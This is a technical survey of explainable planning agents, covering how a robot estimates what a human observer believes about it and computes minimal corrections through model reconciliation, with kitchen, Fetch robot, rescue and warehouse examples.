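# How agents that explain themselves model what a human observer thinks of their behaviour

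## The agent, the observer and the models each of them holds

Explainable agents are robots and computer programs that can explain their own behaviour to people. Research on them draws on automated planning, robotics, psychology and philosophy. Much of it starts from the fact that people mostly ask for an explanation when something differs from what they expected. An agent that explains itself therefore needs some representation of what the person watching it, the observer, believes about it.

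In *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai and Nagai (2021) give the example of a user who asks a robot for a cold fizzy drink. The robot heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator, which looks to the user like a mistake. But the user's younger brother drank the cold one that morning, so the robot plans to get another from the pantry, pour it into a cup and add ice. The plan is sensible, and it looks odd only to someone who believes there is still a cold drink in the refrigerator.

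The answers that Sakai and Nagai suggest for the robot correct different parts of the user's understanding. Mentioning the brother corrects a belief about the state of the kitchen, and mentioning the ice tells the user about something the robot can do. In another version of the story, the robot answers that its choice will let the user have a cold drink when going out later, which corrects the user's idea of the goal. Reciting all of its reasons would not help, because they contain far more detail than a user can take in. The robot has to estimate what the user believes, compare that with its own model, and pick out what the user is missing.

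### Plans, actions and costs

The technical vocabulary comes from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, write a planning model as five components:

$$M = \langle F, A, I, G, C \rangle$$

$F$ is the set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the bottle is in the pantry", and a state is the set of facts true at a given moment. $A$ is the set of actions available to the agent, $I$ is the state it starts from, and $G$ is the set of facts it has to make true. $C$ gives the cost of each action, which can be time, energy or anything else worth saving.

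Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. To take the bottle from the pantry, the robot and the bottle must both be in the pantry. Afterwards, the robot is holding the bottle, and the bottle is no longer in the pantry. In symbols, an action $a$ can run in a state $s$ if $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and it leads to the state $(s \setminus \text{dels}(a)) \cup \text{adds}(a)$, where $\text{dels}(a)$ is the set of facts the action makes false and $\text{adds}(a)$ is the set it makes true.

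A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if carrying it out from the starting state reaches the goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan has a lower cost.

A plan is optimal only relative to a model. Suppose the optimal plan is the one with the fewest actions. The robot can fetch a drink in five actions by going to the pantry, taking the bottle, pouring it into a cup, adding ice and bringing the cup to the user. Going to the refrigerator, taking a cold drink and bringing it over would take only three, but the refrigerator has no cold drinks, so a precondition of the second action is false. The five-action plan is therefore optimal in the robot's model, while the three-action plan is optimal in the model of an observer who thinks the refrigerator is stocked.

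### Whose model of what

Sreedharan and his co-authors use a separate symbol for each model. The agent's model, $M^R$ (R for robot), is what the agent uses to decide. The observer's model, $M_h^R$, is what the human believes about the agent's state, actions and goal. The agent cannot access this model directly, so it uses an estimated observer model, $\widetilde{M}_h^R$, where the tilde marks an approximation. These three are all models of the agent. The human's own goals and abilities form another model, $M^H$, and to be useful, an agent also needs an estimate of that model, $\widetilde{M}_r^H$.

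| Model | Symbol | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's model | $M^R$ | No cold drink in the refrigerator, a warm one in the pantry, ice available |
| Observer's model | $M_h^R$ | The robot can get a cold drink from the refrigerator |
| Estimated observer model | $\widetilde{M}_h^R$ | Whatever the robot takes the user to believe about it, rightly or wrongly |
| Agent's estimate of the human's own goals and abilities | $\widetilde{M}_r^H$ | The user is thirsty and is going out later |

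The last row is easy to confuse with the one above it, and the two do different jobs. An estimate of the user's own goals lets the robot help, or at least keep out of the way. An estimate of what the user believes about the robot lets it act as the user expects or explain why it does not. A robot could predict to the minute when its user will want a drink and still have no estimate of where the user thinks the drinks are. Sreedharan and colleagues add that the observer's model is a model of expectation, so the agent may be unable to execute the plans that follow from it. The trip to the refrigerator is such a plan. (Some earlier papers from the same group write the observer's model as $M_R^H$, with the letters the other way round.)

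Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs to oneself and others theory of mind, a definition given in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026). It includes understanding that someone else can be wrong about a fact. In the Sally-Anne test, the classic test for children, a child predicts where Sally will look for an object that someone moved while she was away. The kitchen case has the same structure, with the user in Sally's place. An agent that represents a person's beliefs about the agent itself goes one level deeper. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) calls this second-order theory of mind and models it as two networks of probabilities over the same variables, one for the robot and one for the user's idea of the robot. Using the same variables is convenient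 because any mismatch then lies in the probabilities, but it assumes that the user thinks about the robot in the robot's own categories.

### Two gaps

The gap between the agent's model and the observer's model makes explanation necessary. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, state this as a comparison of costs. Take the plan that is optimal for the agent and work out what it costs in the observer's model. If the observer's model contains a cheaper plan, the agent's behaviour is inexplicable to that observer:

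$$C_{M_h^R}(\pi^*(M^R)) > C_{M_h^R}(\pi^*(M_h^R))$$

Here $\pi^*(M)$ is an optimal plan in the model $M$, and $C_M(\pi)$ is the cost of the plan $\pi$ in that model. In the kitchen example, the left side is 5 and the right side is 3. If the user also does not know that the robot can add ice, the pantry plan never produces a cold drink in the user's model, so it fails there rather than just having a higher cost.

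In a rescue team, for example, a robot inside a damaged building may plan with an up-to-date map while its commander outside has a map from before the disaster, which still shows a rubble-filled passage as open. The robot's detour is optimal on its own map but looks wasteful on the commander's. The robot could report every change it has found, but that would overload the commander, who is busy running the operation.

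Even good behaviour can need explaining. Sreedharan et al. point out that a toddler who made the best possible chess move would baffle us. The need for explanation shrinks as the two models converge, which is why people who have worked together for years can manage with few words.

The inequality somewhat overestimates the observer, since it assumes a person who can work out the best plan in their own model. Someone may have every fact right and still not see why a plan is good. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) lists people's limited power of inference as one reason explanations are needed, alongside the difference between the models.

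When the agent's model and the observer's differ, either may be wrong. Besch and her co-authors built their system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm. In their example, a user asks why the robot cannot grasp a "greenish cup". The robot's database includes a green mug, but the robot has not located one in the scene, and it tells the user so. If the mug is in plain view and the robot has failed to detect it, the user can correct the robot.

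An explanation can fail when the agent's estimate of the observer's model is wrong. Suppose the robot estimates that the user already knows the refrigerator is empty but doesn't know about the ice. It therefore explains only the ice. The explanation is true, but the user, who didn't know the refrigerator was empty, still wonders why the robot walked past it. The robot counts the explanation as successful because it can check the result only against its own estimate of the user's model.

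In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), a robot records where objects are and estimates where a person believes they are. It lists each object in its own record that is more than a set distance from every object of the same kind in the estimate. A language model then selects the objects that matter for the person's current activity, and the robot tells the person about them. Because the robot compares its record with an estimate rather than with the person's actual beliefs, it misses false beliefs that the estimate leaves out and can give needless warnings about false beliefs the person doesn't hold.

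This problem is less serious if the estimates can be made accurate. Early planning work avoided it by assuming that the agent knows the observer's model. Besch and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic for assistive robots, because spelling out everything one believes is a burden, and a person may not realise that the robot does not know about some object or action.

### From expert systems to the social sciences

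Programs that explain themselves are much older than this way of framing the problem. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, the best known, advised physicians on infections and their treatment. When it asked for information, the user could type "WHY?" to see the rule it was trying to apply and the conclusion that rule would support. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and laypeople would more readily accept a program that could explain its actions. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of this history, physicians ranked explaining decisions first among fifteen desirable abilities of a diagnostic system, and never making an incorrect diagnosis fourteenth.

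These early explanations justified a conclusion in the program's own terms. Under one MYCIN rule, an infection in a patient who lives in the San Joaquin Valley may be fungal. The program could print the rule, but it had no representation of why living there would matter. In 1988 the computer scientists Johanna Moore and William Swartout called the assumption behind such systems the "recap as explanation" myth, because an accurate replay of the program's steps may still not be what the user wanted to know.

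Some researchers had by then begun to model the user. GUIDON, a teaching program built on MYCIN, worked backwards through MYCIN's rules from the data a student asked for and the hypotheses the student proposed, to find the rules the student was not considering. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1982) described a prototype in which users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. Each concept in a chain of causes had a complexity score, and by default the program mentioned only concepts that scored between the user's rating and two points above it, the end of the chain, and anything especially important. When a user at level 3 asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones, the program mentioned three of the eight concepts in the chain, explaining that the gland raises calcium in the blood and that the calcium leads to stones. If the user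 asked for more detail, it added the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine.

A single number captures little about a person. Paris (1988), in *Tailoring Object Descriptions to a User's Level of Expertise*, argued that what readers know should change the kind of information they get as well as the amount. The advising system in *Tailoring Explanations for the User* inferred the user's goal from a short stretch of dialogue and chose a point of view to suit that goal. Kass and Finin (1988), in *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations*, wanted the program to build a separate model of each user by "eavesdropping" on its own conversation with that person. Most of these models recorded what the user knew about a subject such as medicine, and few recorded what the user expected the program to do. Kass and Finin's model came closest to the observer's model in the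 modern sense, because it also covered the user's beliefs about the knowledge the system reasons with.

In one story, a priest asks the imprisoned bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that that's where the money is. The priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than something else. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, made this sort of contrast central to a review that drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences. Miller argues that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, which is called the foil. The foil narrows down what the agent has to explain and indicates which part of the agent's model the observer does not understand. People often leave the foil unspoken, so the agent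 has to infer it. Miller also reports the view of the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber that people sometimes ask plain questions out of curiosity, with no foil in mind, and keep contrastive questions for events that surprise them.

Explanations are also selective. An event may have many causes, and people choose one or two as the explanation, with some bias. Finally, explanations are social. They transfer knowledge and are "presented relative to the explainer's beliefs about the explainee's beliefs". When the explainer is an artificial agent, its beliefs about the explainee's beliefs are the estimated observer model.

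### Four ways to represent the observer

Researchers disagree about what form that estimate should take. Some represent the observer's model as a planning model like the agent's own and have the agent tell the observer where that model is wrong, which is called model reconciliation. Others treat the observer's model as unknown, so the agent either allows for several possible models or learns from people's reactions what they find puzzling. A third group assumes the observer infers the agent's goals from its behaviour, and has the agent choose its actions with those inferences in mind. The most recent approach, used by Besch's robot, leaves out the formal model and uses a language model to infer the person's beliefs from what they say and ask.

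## Correcting a known planning model of the observer

Model reconciliation treats an explanation as a set of corrections to what the observer believes about the agent. Before Chakraborti and colleagues proposed it, planners that explained their plans mostly did so in terms of their own model. For example, a planner might justify each action by naming the fact it makes true and the later action that needs that fact. Chakraborti and colleagues called this a "soliloquy". It can help an expert who is debugging the planner and knows its model well, but few people who watch a robot work have that expertise.

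In the kitchen example, the robot could justify every step of its trip to the pantry. It goes there to reach the bottle, takes the bottle so that it can pour, and adds ice to cool the drink. These reasons are true, but the user may still wonder why it didn't go to the refrigerator. No step of the pantry plan depends on the refrigerator being empty, so the robot wouldn't mention that fact when justifying the steps. It can find out that the user needs to hear it only by looking at the user's model.

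An observer may be puzzled because their model differs from the agent's or because they reason less well than the planner. A soliloquy may help with the reasoning, but if the models differ, it will include the difference only by chance. Model reconciliation searches for the difference directly. Its success can also be tested, because the corrected observer model should not contain a better plan than the agent's.

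Explanations are contrastive, meaning that they show why the agent chose one plan rather than another. Chakraborti's group therefore required the plan to be at least as good as every alternative in the observer's corrected model, which is stricter than requiring only that the plan work.

### The model reconciliation problem

To correct a model piece by piece, the agent first breaks it into features. A feature is a single statement of one of six kinds: a fact holds at the start, a fact belongs to the goal, an action has a certain precondition, an action makes a certain fact true, an action makes a certain fact false, or an action has a certain cost. The function $\Gamma$ turns a model $M$ into the set of its features, $\Gamma(M)$. The differences between the two models are the features that appear in one set but not in the other, written

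$$\Gamma(M^R)\,\Delta\,\Gamma(M_h^R)$$

A correction can only add a feature that only the agent's model has or remove one that only the observer's model has, so every correction is true as far as the agent knows. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this restriction, the agent could use the same search to find explanations it knows to be false.

The problem itself consists of the two models and a plan $\pi^*$ that is optimal in the agent's model but not in the observer's. A plan that fails in a model has infinite cost there. The solution is a set of corrections $\mathcal{E}$, which turns the observer's model into an updated model $\widehat{M}_h^R = M_h^R + \mathcal{E}$. With $C^*_M$ for the cost of the cheapest plan in a model $M$, the explanation is complete if the agent's plan is optimal in the updated model:

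$$C_{\widehat{M}_h^R}(\pi^*) = C^*_{\widehat{M}_h^R}$$

The original, weaker definition of an explanation accepts any set of corrections that narrows the gap between the cost of the agent's plan and the cost of the best plan in the observer's model, even if some gap remains.

### The Fetch robot

The standard example is Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. Before driving, Fetch has to tuck in its arm and crouch (lower its torso), or it may topple over. It has a separate action for crouching, but tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Its best plan for carrying a block from one place to another therefore has four actions: pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, and put the block down.

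The observer expects only three: pick up the block, move, and put it down. The robot's model contains three features that the observer's model lacks:

- Moving requires a tucked arm.
- Moving requires crouching.
- Tucking the arm makes the robot crouch.

If every action costs 1, the robot's plan costs 4 in the observer's model, while the best plan there costs 3. Tucking the arm looks like a wasted step. Three features allow eight possible models, depending on what the observer has learned:

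| What the observer has learned | Best plan in their model | The robot's plan in their model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 actions | One action too long |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | 4 actions | Optimal |
| Moving requires crouching | 4 actions | Fails, since the robot never seems to crouch |
| Tucking makes the robot crouch | 3 actions | One action too long |
| Moving requires a tucked arm and crouching | 5 actions | Fails, for the same reason |
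| Moving requires a tucked arm, and tucking makes the robot crouch | 4 actions | Optimal |
| Moving requires crouching, and tucking makes the robot crouch | 4 actions | Optimal, but tied with crouching instead of tucking |
| All three | 4 actions | Optimal |

Of the three corrections, only telling the observer that moving requires a tucked arm is enough on its own. The three-action plan then no longer works in the observer's model, and no other plan is shorter than the robot's.

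This explanation can stop working if the observer later learns another true fact about the robot. Suppose they read in the manual that moving also requires crouching, but still don't know that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch. They would then expect five actions, including a separate crouch, and the robot's plan would look as though it should fail.

An explanation that stays valid whatever else the observer may learn about the robot's model needs two corrections. Chakraborti and colleagues give the pair "moving requires crouching" and "tucking makes the robot crouch". (Their printed version of the first correction refers to the drive back from the second place to the first, which must be a slip, because that correction would have no effect on the plan.) Replacing the first correction with "moving requires a tucked arm" works equally well, so there can be more than one lasting explanation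 of the smallest size.

Their pair also leaves two plans tied, so an observer who hears it will think the robot could just as well have crouched without tucking its arm. The plan needs no more explanation under the formal definition, since it is already optimal, but a person might still ask why the robot chose to tuck its arm.

### Searching for the smallest explanation

To find the smallest complete explanation, the agent searches through whole models using A\*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, it examines the model with the fewest corrections in total, counting those already made and an estimate of those still needed.

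For Fetch, the search starts from the observer's uncorrected model. The best plan in that model has three actions, while the robot's plan has four, so the search generates the three models that are one correction away. It tests these in the same way until it reaches the one in which moving requires a tucked arm. The search tests all single corrections before any pairs, and all pairs before any sets of three, so the first complete explanation it finds is also the smallest.

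The search is slow because each test requires solving a planning problem, and $n$ differences produce up to $2^n$ models. The agent can save time by first trying corrections to actions that appear in its own plan or in the plan the observer currently expects. A correction to any other action can't improve the agent's plan relative to the expected one.

### Four requirements and five kinds of explanation

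Chakraborti and colleagues judge explanations by four requirements. The first is completeness, as defined above. Completeness matters even when the agent's plan is better than the one the observer expects. Suppose a commander believes that a corridor is blocked and expects the robot to take a long detour. If the robot explains that the corridor is open, its route becomes possible on the commander's map, but so may an even shorter route through the corridor and a door that the commander doesn't know is locked. The commander would then wonder why the robot didn't take the shorter route.

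Conciseness means that the explanation is short, on the assumption that more corrections are harder to take in. Monotonicity means that no further true correction can undo the explanation. Formally, the plan has to be optimal in every model $M'$ that contains the corrections in $\mathcal{E}$ and any number of the remaining ones:

$$C_{M'}(\pi^*) = C^*_{M'} \quad \text{for every } M' = M_h^R + \mathcal{E}' \text{ with } \mathcal{E} \subseteq \mathcal{E}'$$

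Computability concerns the agent's side, and is a matter of how easily it can work the explanation out. The requirements pull against each other, and each kind of explanation gives up something different:

| Kind of explanation | What the agent tells the observer | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Easy to compute | Corrections for Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | Every difference concerning the actions in its plan | No | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
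| Model patch | Every difference | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Minimally complete | The smallest complete set | Yes | Yes | No | Not always | 1 |
| Minimally monotonic | The smallest monotonic set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not always | 2 |
| Approximate minimally complete | The smallest set that passes a quicker test | Not always | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |

Like a soliloquy, a plan patch is limited to the actions in the plan, so the kitchen robot could use it to mention the ice but not the empty refrigerator. A patch may also include differences that don't matter, as it does for Fetch.

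Withholding true information can be reasonable. Doctors tell their patients less than they tell their colleagues, and schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. A minimally complete explanation also leaves out true information, so the observer may later learn something that makes the agent's behaviour puzzling again.

To see how much shorter the minimal explanations are, Chakraborti and colleagues tested them on three standard planning domains: stacking blocks, delivering packages and operating a planetary rover. They created the observer's models by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the agent's model. When the two models had ten differences, the smallest complete explanation needed two or three corrections in the block problems and one or two in the rover problems. The package problems had only five differences, but the explanation still needed four or five corrections,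 so how much the agent can leave out depends heavily on the domain.

The search took from about 12 seconds to two minutes on these problems. Finding a minimally monotonic explanation took less than 15 seconds for each package problem but much longer in the other two domains, with each rover problem taking over half an hour. This second search starts from the agent's model instead and looks for the largest set of differences that the agent can safely leave uncorrected. It ended quickly on most of the package problems because leaving out any one correction invalidated the explanation.

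The time needed also rises steeply with the number of differences. In two of the four block problems, finding the smallest complete explanation took about 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. An observer could easily have ten wrong or missing beliefs about a complicated robot, so the exact method is practical only when the observer already understands the robot fairly well.

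To avoid working out the best plan in every candidate model, the approximate version checks that the agent's plan reaches the goal, that the plan's cost has fallen or the observer's expected plan has stopped working, and that every action in the plan supplies something a later action or the goal needs. In two of the package problems, this cut the time from over 90 seconds to about 36, but it returned three corrections where a complete explanation needed five.

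The agent can do less work if the observer says what they expected. Ordinary model reconciliation treats every plan in the observer's model as a possible foil, even those the observer hasn't thought of. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a version in which the observer names one or more foils, and the agent looks for the smallest set of corrections to the observer's model that makes its own plan cost no more than any of them. The explanation may be shorter, but if the observer responds with another foil, explaining takes more than one round.

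### Changing the plan instead of explaining it

An agent can also avoid explanations by doing what the observer expects. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, define explicability as how close a plan is to the expectations of an observer who knows the goal. In their example, a robot has an arm that sticks out and might hit a wall on the direct route, so the robot prefers a roundabout one. An observer who hasn't thought about the arm expects the robot to go straight to the goal, so the direct route is the explicable one.

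An explicable plan has to work in the agent's model and be optimal or close to optimal in the observer's. Such a plan may not exist. Fetch can't move without tucking its arm, so it can't carry out the three-action plan, and no other plan is optimal for an observer whose model hasn't been corrected. In other cases an explicable plan exists but is too inefficient, for example because the observer doesn't know about something the agent can do.

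Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine the two approaches. Their agent chooses a plan $\pi$ and an explanation $\mathcal{E}$ together. The plan has to work in the agent's model and be optimal in the observer's corrected model, but it need not be the agent's best plan. Among all such pairs, the agent picks the one that minimises

$$|\mathcal{E}| + \alpha \left( C_{M^R}(\pi) - C^*_{M^R} \right)$$

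The first term is the number of corrections. The second is the extra cost of the plan compared with the agent's best plan, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is zero, the agent picks the plan that needs the fewest corrections, whatever its cost. If $\alpha$ is large enough, the agent picks an optimal plan and explains it. Choosing the plan and the explanation together still helps when several plans are optimal, because the agent can pick the one that needs the fewest corrections.

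In one example, a software update lets a Mars rover carry all its samples at once, but a Martian who has been spying on it knows only the old, cautious version. The Martian believes that before the rover photographs anything, it must collect soil and rock at that spot and send the data to its lander. At the right place, the rover needs one action to take the picture, but the Martian expects six. Depending on the task, explaining the rover's best plan can take up to six corrections to the Martian's model, so the rover may choose to do some unnecessary sampling that the Martian expects.

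The choice is more serious for a robot in a damaged building, which may have little bandwidth for explanations. In one case, the robot can clear away some rubble and follow a route close to the one its commander expects, which requires one correction to the commander's map. Or it can go through a newly opened gap, which is cheaper but requires three corrections. Across a set of such maps, Chakraborti and colleagues report the following averages:

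| Choice | Corrections | Cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| A compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| The plan the commander expects | 0 | 16 |

These averages come from different sets of maps, but treating them as three options in a single problem shows how $\alpha$ affects the robot's choice. The best plan scores 2.5, the compromise scores $1 + 3\alpha$, and the expected plan scores $10.5\alpha$. The robot should choose the expected plan if $\alpha$ is below about 0.13, the compromise if $\alpha$ is between 0.13 and 0.5, and the best plan if $\alpha$ is higher. Following the expected plan almost triples the cost of the plan, so it makes sense only if explanations are very burdensome.

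The designer has to choose $\alpha$, and the formula counts only the costs on the robot's side. It leaves out the effort the observer needs to understand a long explanation or an unexpected plan. Sreedharan and colleagues use a broader formula with separate weights for the cost of the plan, the cost of communicating and any puzzlement that remains after the explanation. The communication cost can include the observer's effort. With this formula, an agent may leave a plan slightly puzzling if the communication cost of explaining it fully is too high.

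They also show how to make explaining part of the plan. The planner tracks both the real state of the world and the observer's beliefs about it, and treats an explanation as an action that changes those beliefs. It can then decide when to explain as well as what to explain. Ordinary actions can change beliefs too, so a robot might demonstrate a new skill instead of describing it.

### Logical, probabilistic and hybrid versions

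Planning is not the only kind of reasoning an agent may have to explain. A scheduling program, for example, may have to explain why it couldn't meet someone's request. *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning* (2020) therefore restates the problem in terms of two knowledge bases, which are sets of logical formulas. The agent's knowledge base, $KB_a$, entails a conclusion $\varphi$, which means that $\varphi$ must be true if all the formulas are. The observer's knowledge base, $KB_h$, doesn't entail it. To explain $\varphi$, the agent supplies formulas $\epsilon^+$ from its own knowledge base and, if these contradict something the observer believes, identifies formulas $\epsilon^-$ for the observer to give up:

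$$(KB_h \cup \epsilon^+) \setminus \epsilon^- \models \varphi$$

Planning fits into this scheme as a special case, with the statement that a certain plan is optimal as the conclusion.

*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) gives an algorithm for finding the smallest set of new formulas. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, trace a version of it on an abstract example, which can be restated with a kitchen robot. The robot is trying to explain to a user that a bottle is in the pantry. It knows that the bottle is either there or in the refrigerator. A bottle in the refrigerator would trigger the shelf sensor, and putting it there would raise the count on the door, but the sensor shows nothing and the count hasn't changed. The user believes that the bottle is in the refrigerator,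 but has seen that the sensor shows nothing.

The robot has two arguments that the bottle isn't in the refrigerator. The door argument takes three formulas: the bottle is in one of the two places, putting it in the refrigerator would have raised the door count, and the count hasn't changed. The sensor argument takes only two, because the user already knows the sensor reading. The algorithm picks the sensor argument and has the user give up the belief that the bottle is in the refrigerator. If the user had looked at the door count instead of the sensor, the door argument would have been shorter.

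The algorithm collects groups of formulas such that every explanation must contain at least one formula from each group. In this example, every explanation needs the statement that the bottle is in one of the two places. It also needs the sensor rule or the door rule, and it needs the sensor rule or the fact that the count hasn't changed. The smallest set with a member in every group, called a minimal hitting set, consists of the statement about the two places and the sensor rule. The algorithm starts with no groups, computes the smallest hitting set for the groups it has found so far, and checks whether the conclusion follows from it. If not, it finds another group and tries again.

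Vasileiou and colleagues also allow for uncertainty about what the observer believes. Each formula $\phi_i$ in the observer's model has a weight $w_i$, and a possible state of the world $\omega$ is more probable the more weight it satisfies:

$$P_h(\omega) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\Bigl( \sum_{i\,:\,\omega \models \phi_i} w_i \Bigr)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An explanation no longer has to prove its conclusion. The new formulas have to make the conclusion more probable, and rejecting the formulas in $\epsilon^-$ has to make the new formulas more probable:

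$$P_h(\varphi \mid \epsilon^+) > P_h(\varphi) \quad \text{and} \quad P_h(\epsilon^+ \mid \neg\epsilon^-) > P_h(\epsilon^+)$$

The second condition deals with explanations that would convince the observer if the observer believed them. Suppose a user believes, with weight 2 each, that someone went shopping yesterday and that the refrigerator can't be empty after a shopping trip. The robot says that the refrigerator is empty and that an empty refrigerator means a trip to the pantry. If the user accepts both statements, the probability of a trip to the pantry rises from 50% to 100%. But in the user's model, the two statements together have a probability of less than 10%. If the user also accepts that the refrigerator is empty despite the shopping, the probability of the two statements rises to 50%. The explanation therefore has to address the belief about shopping, even though that belief isn't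 part of the robot's reasoning.

However, the weights can represent either a user's uncertainty about whether the refrigerator is empty or the robot's uncertainty about what a confident user believes. Vasileiou and colleagues mention both as reasons for using probabilities, but a single set of weights doesn't separate them. The two cases could call for different responses, since the robot could resolve its own uncertainty by asking the user.

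In their tests, the version without probabilities solved 25 of 37 planning problems within 500 seconds when the observer's knowledge base was missing a tenth of its formulas, and 22 when it was missing half. The probabilistic version solved 28 and 24 respectively, but did worse than the other version on randomly generated logic problems. The tests used artificial observers and measured only computational performance.

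Some systems, called hybrid systems, also have quantities that change continuously, such as the charge in a battery. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, uses model reconciliation to explain why no plan exists for a task that the observer thinks is possible. Since the agent has no plan to test for optimality, the aim is to correct the observer's model until it contains no plan for the task either.

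Sarwar's example is a warehouse robot that has to carry a box across a grid of cells. Its battery holds 10 units, and crossing a cell normally uses 2. The goal is at least six cells away, so the robot has to recharge on the way. The observer knows this but doesn't know about some of the obstacles or about oil on the floor that doubles battery use in certain cells.

The program goes through the routes the observer might expect. For each one, it first ignores the battery and checks whether the route is open on the robot's map. If an obstacle blocks the route, the program reports the obstacle. Otherwise, it checks whether the battery would last in the observer's model. If it wouldn't, the route needs no explanation, because the observer wouldn't expect the robot to take it. For the remaining routes, the program checks the battery in the robot's model and looks for a minimal set of constraints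 that can't all hold at once. Such a set can point to an oily cell that drains the battery before the robot reaches the charger.

In the warehouse, the program could discard about 44% of the routes without explaining them. In a second example, controlling a water level, it could discard 72%. Explaining the failure of a single plan took 0.2 seconds on average, but going through all the plans for a problem took about 23 minutes. The program limits the length of the plans it considers, because no algorithm can decide for every hybrid system whether a plan exists.

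### What the method takes for granted

These methods rely on strong assumptions. One is that the observer's model uses the same language as the agent's. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that both models are in PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems, and the logical versions assume a shared set of basic statements. An observer with no concept of a "crouched" robot can't use a correction about crouching. The agent also assumes that its own model is right, although the observer may respond to an explanation by correcting the agent.

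Another assumption is that the observer is a perfect planner. In a large problem, a person might receive all the right corrections and still believe in a shortcut that doesn't exist. According to Chakraborti and colleagues, almost all the early work on interpretable behaviour assumed perfectly rational observers. A more forgiving test could accept plans that are close to optimal, but it would require deciding how close is close enough for a particular person.

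Besch and colleagues raise another limitation, which is that model reconciliation often explains only why a plan is optimal. Their own system also has to explain differences in what the robot and the user think is in the room. For example, a user may ask why the robot can't find a cup, without comparing two plans. The logical version can handle such questions because its conclusion can be any statement, but it still needs the user's beliefs as input.

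The most troublesome assumption is that the agent knows the observer's model. An agent that knows nothing about the observer can start from an empty model. Sreedharan and colleagues see LIME as an example of this. LIME is a popular method that explains a single decision of a machine-learning system through a simple approximation. But an agent with an empty model can't leave out from its explanations what the observer already knows.

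A monotonic explanation still works when the observer knows more about the robot than the robot's estimate includes. Suppose Fetch's observer already knows that moving requires crouching, but the estimate leaves this out. The one-correction explanation would leave this observer expecting a separate crouch, while the two-correction explanation would still work. A monotonic explanation can still fail if the observer has false beliefs that are missing from the estimate.

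## Hedging over or learning an unknown observer model

An agent rarely knows exactly what its observer believes, but it may know which of those beliefs it is unsure about. A rescue robot, for example, knows which passages have changed since its commander last saw a map, but not which changes the commander has heard about. The agent needs to resolve only the uncertainties that affect whether its plan makes sense to the observer. Some researchers therefore have the agent keep a set of possible observer models and either find an explanation that works for all of them or ask questions to narrow the set. Others have the agent predict which of its actions will look strange, without modelling the observer's beliefs.

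### One explanation for many possible models

Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, divide the features of the observer's model into certain and possible. A possible feature is one the observer may or may not believe, such as a precondition of an action. With $k$ possible features there are $2^k$ possible models, and the method assumes that one is the observer's real model. Possible features can include false beliefs, which monotonic explanations don't allow for.

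Each possible feature $f$ has a probability $p(f)$, and the probability of a whole model $M_i$ is

$$P(M_i) = \prod_{f \in M_i} p(f) \prod_{f \notin M_i} (1 - p(f))$$

where both products cover only the possible features. This treats the features as independent, although someone who has read one page of a robot's manual has probably read the next. The robustness of an explanation $\mathcal{E}$ is the total probability of the models in which it makes the agent's plan optimal:

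$$R(\mathcal{E}) = \sum_{i\,:\,C_{M_i+\mathcal{E}}(\pi^*) \,=\, C^*_{M_i+\mathcal{E}}} P(M_i)$$

An explanation with a robustness of 1 works in every possible model. Sreedharan and his co-authors call it a conformant explanation.

The Fetch robot, which has to tuck its arm before moving, makes a small worked case. Suppose Fetch is sure that the observer doesn't know that moving requires a tucked arm. It is unsure whether the observer knows that moving requires crouching, and whether the observer knows that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch. If it gives both a probability of 0.5, there are four equally likely models:

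| What the observer already knows | No explanation | "Moving requires a tucked arm" | The same, plus "tucking makes me crouch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | Plan too long | Optimal | Optimal |
| Moving requires crouching | Plan fails | Plan fails | Optimal |
| Tucking makes the robot crouch | Plan too long | Optimal | Optimal |
| Both facts | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |
| **Robustness** | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

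The single correction fails only for an observer who knows that moving requires crouching but not that tucking satisfies that requirement. If one observer in ten knew about crouching, the robustness of the single correction would be 0.95, and the second correction might not be worth the observer's time.

Robustness measures only the robot's own uncertainty, whereas the weights that Vasileiou and colleagues use can also stand for an observer who is unsure.

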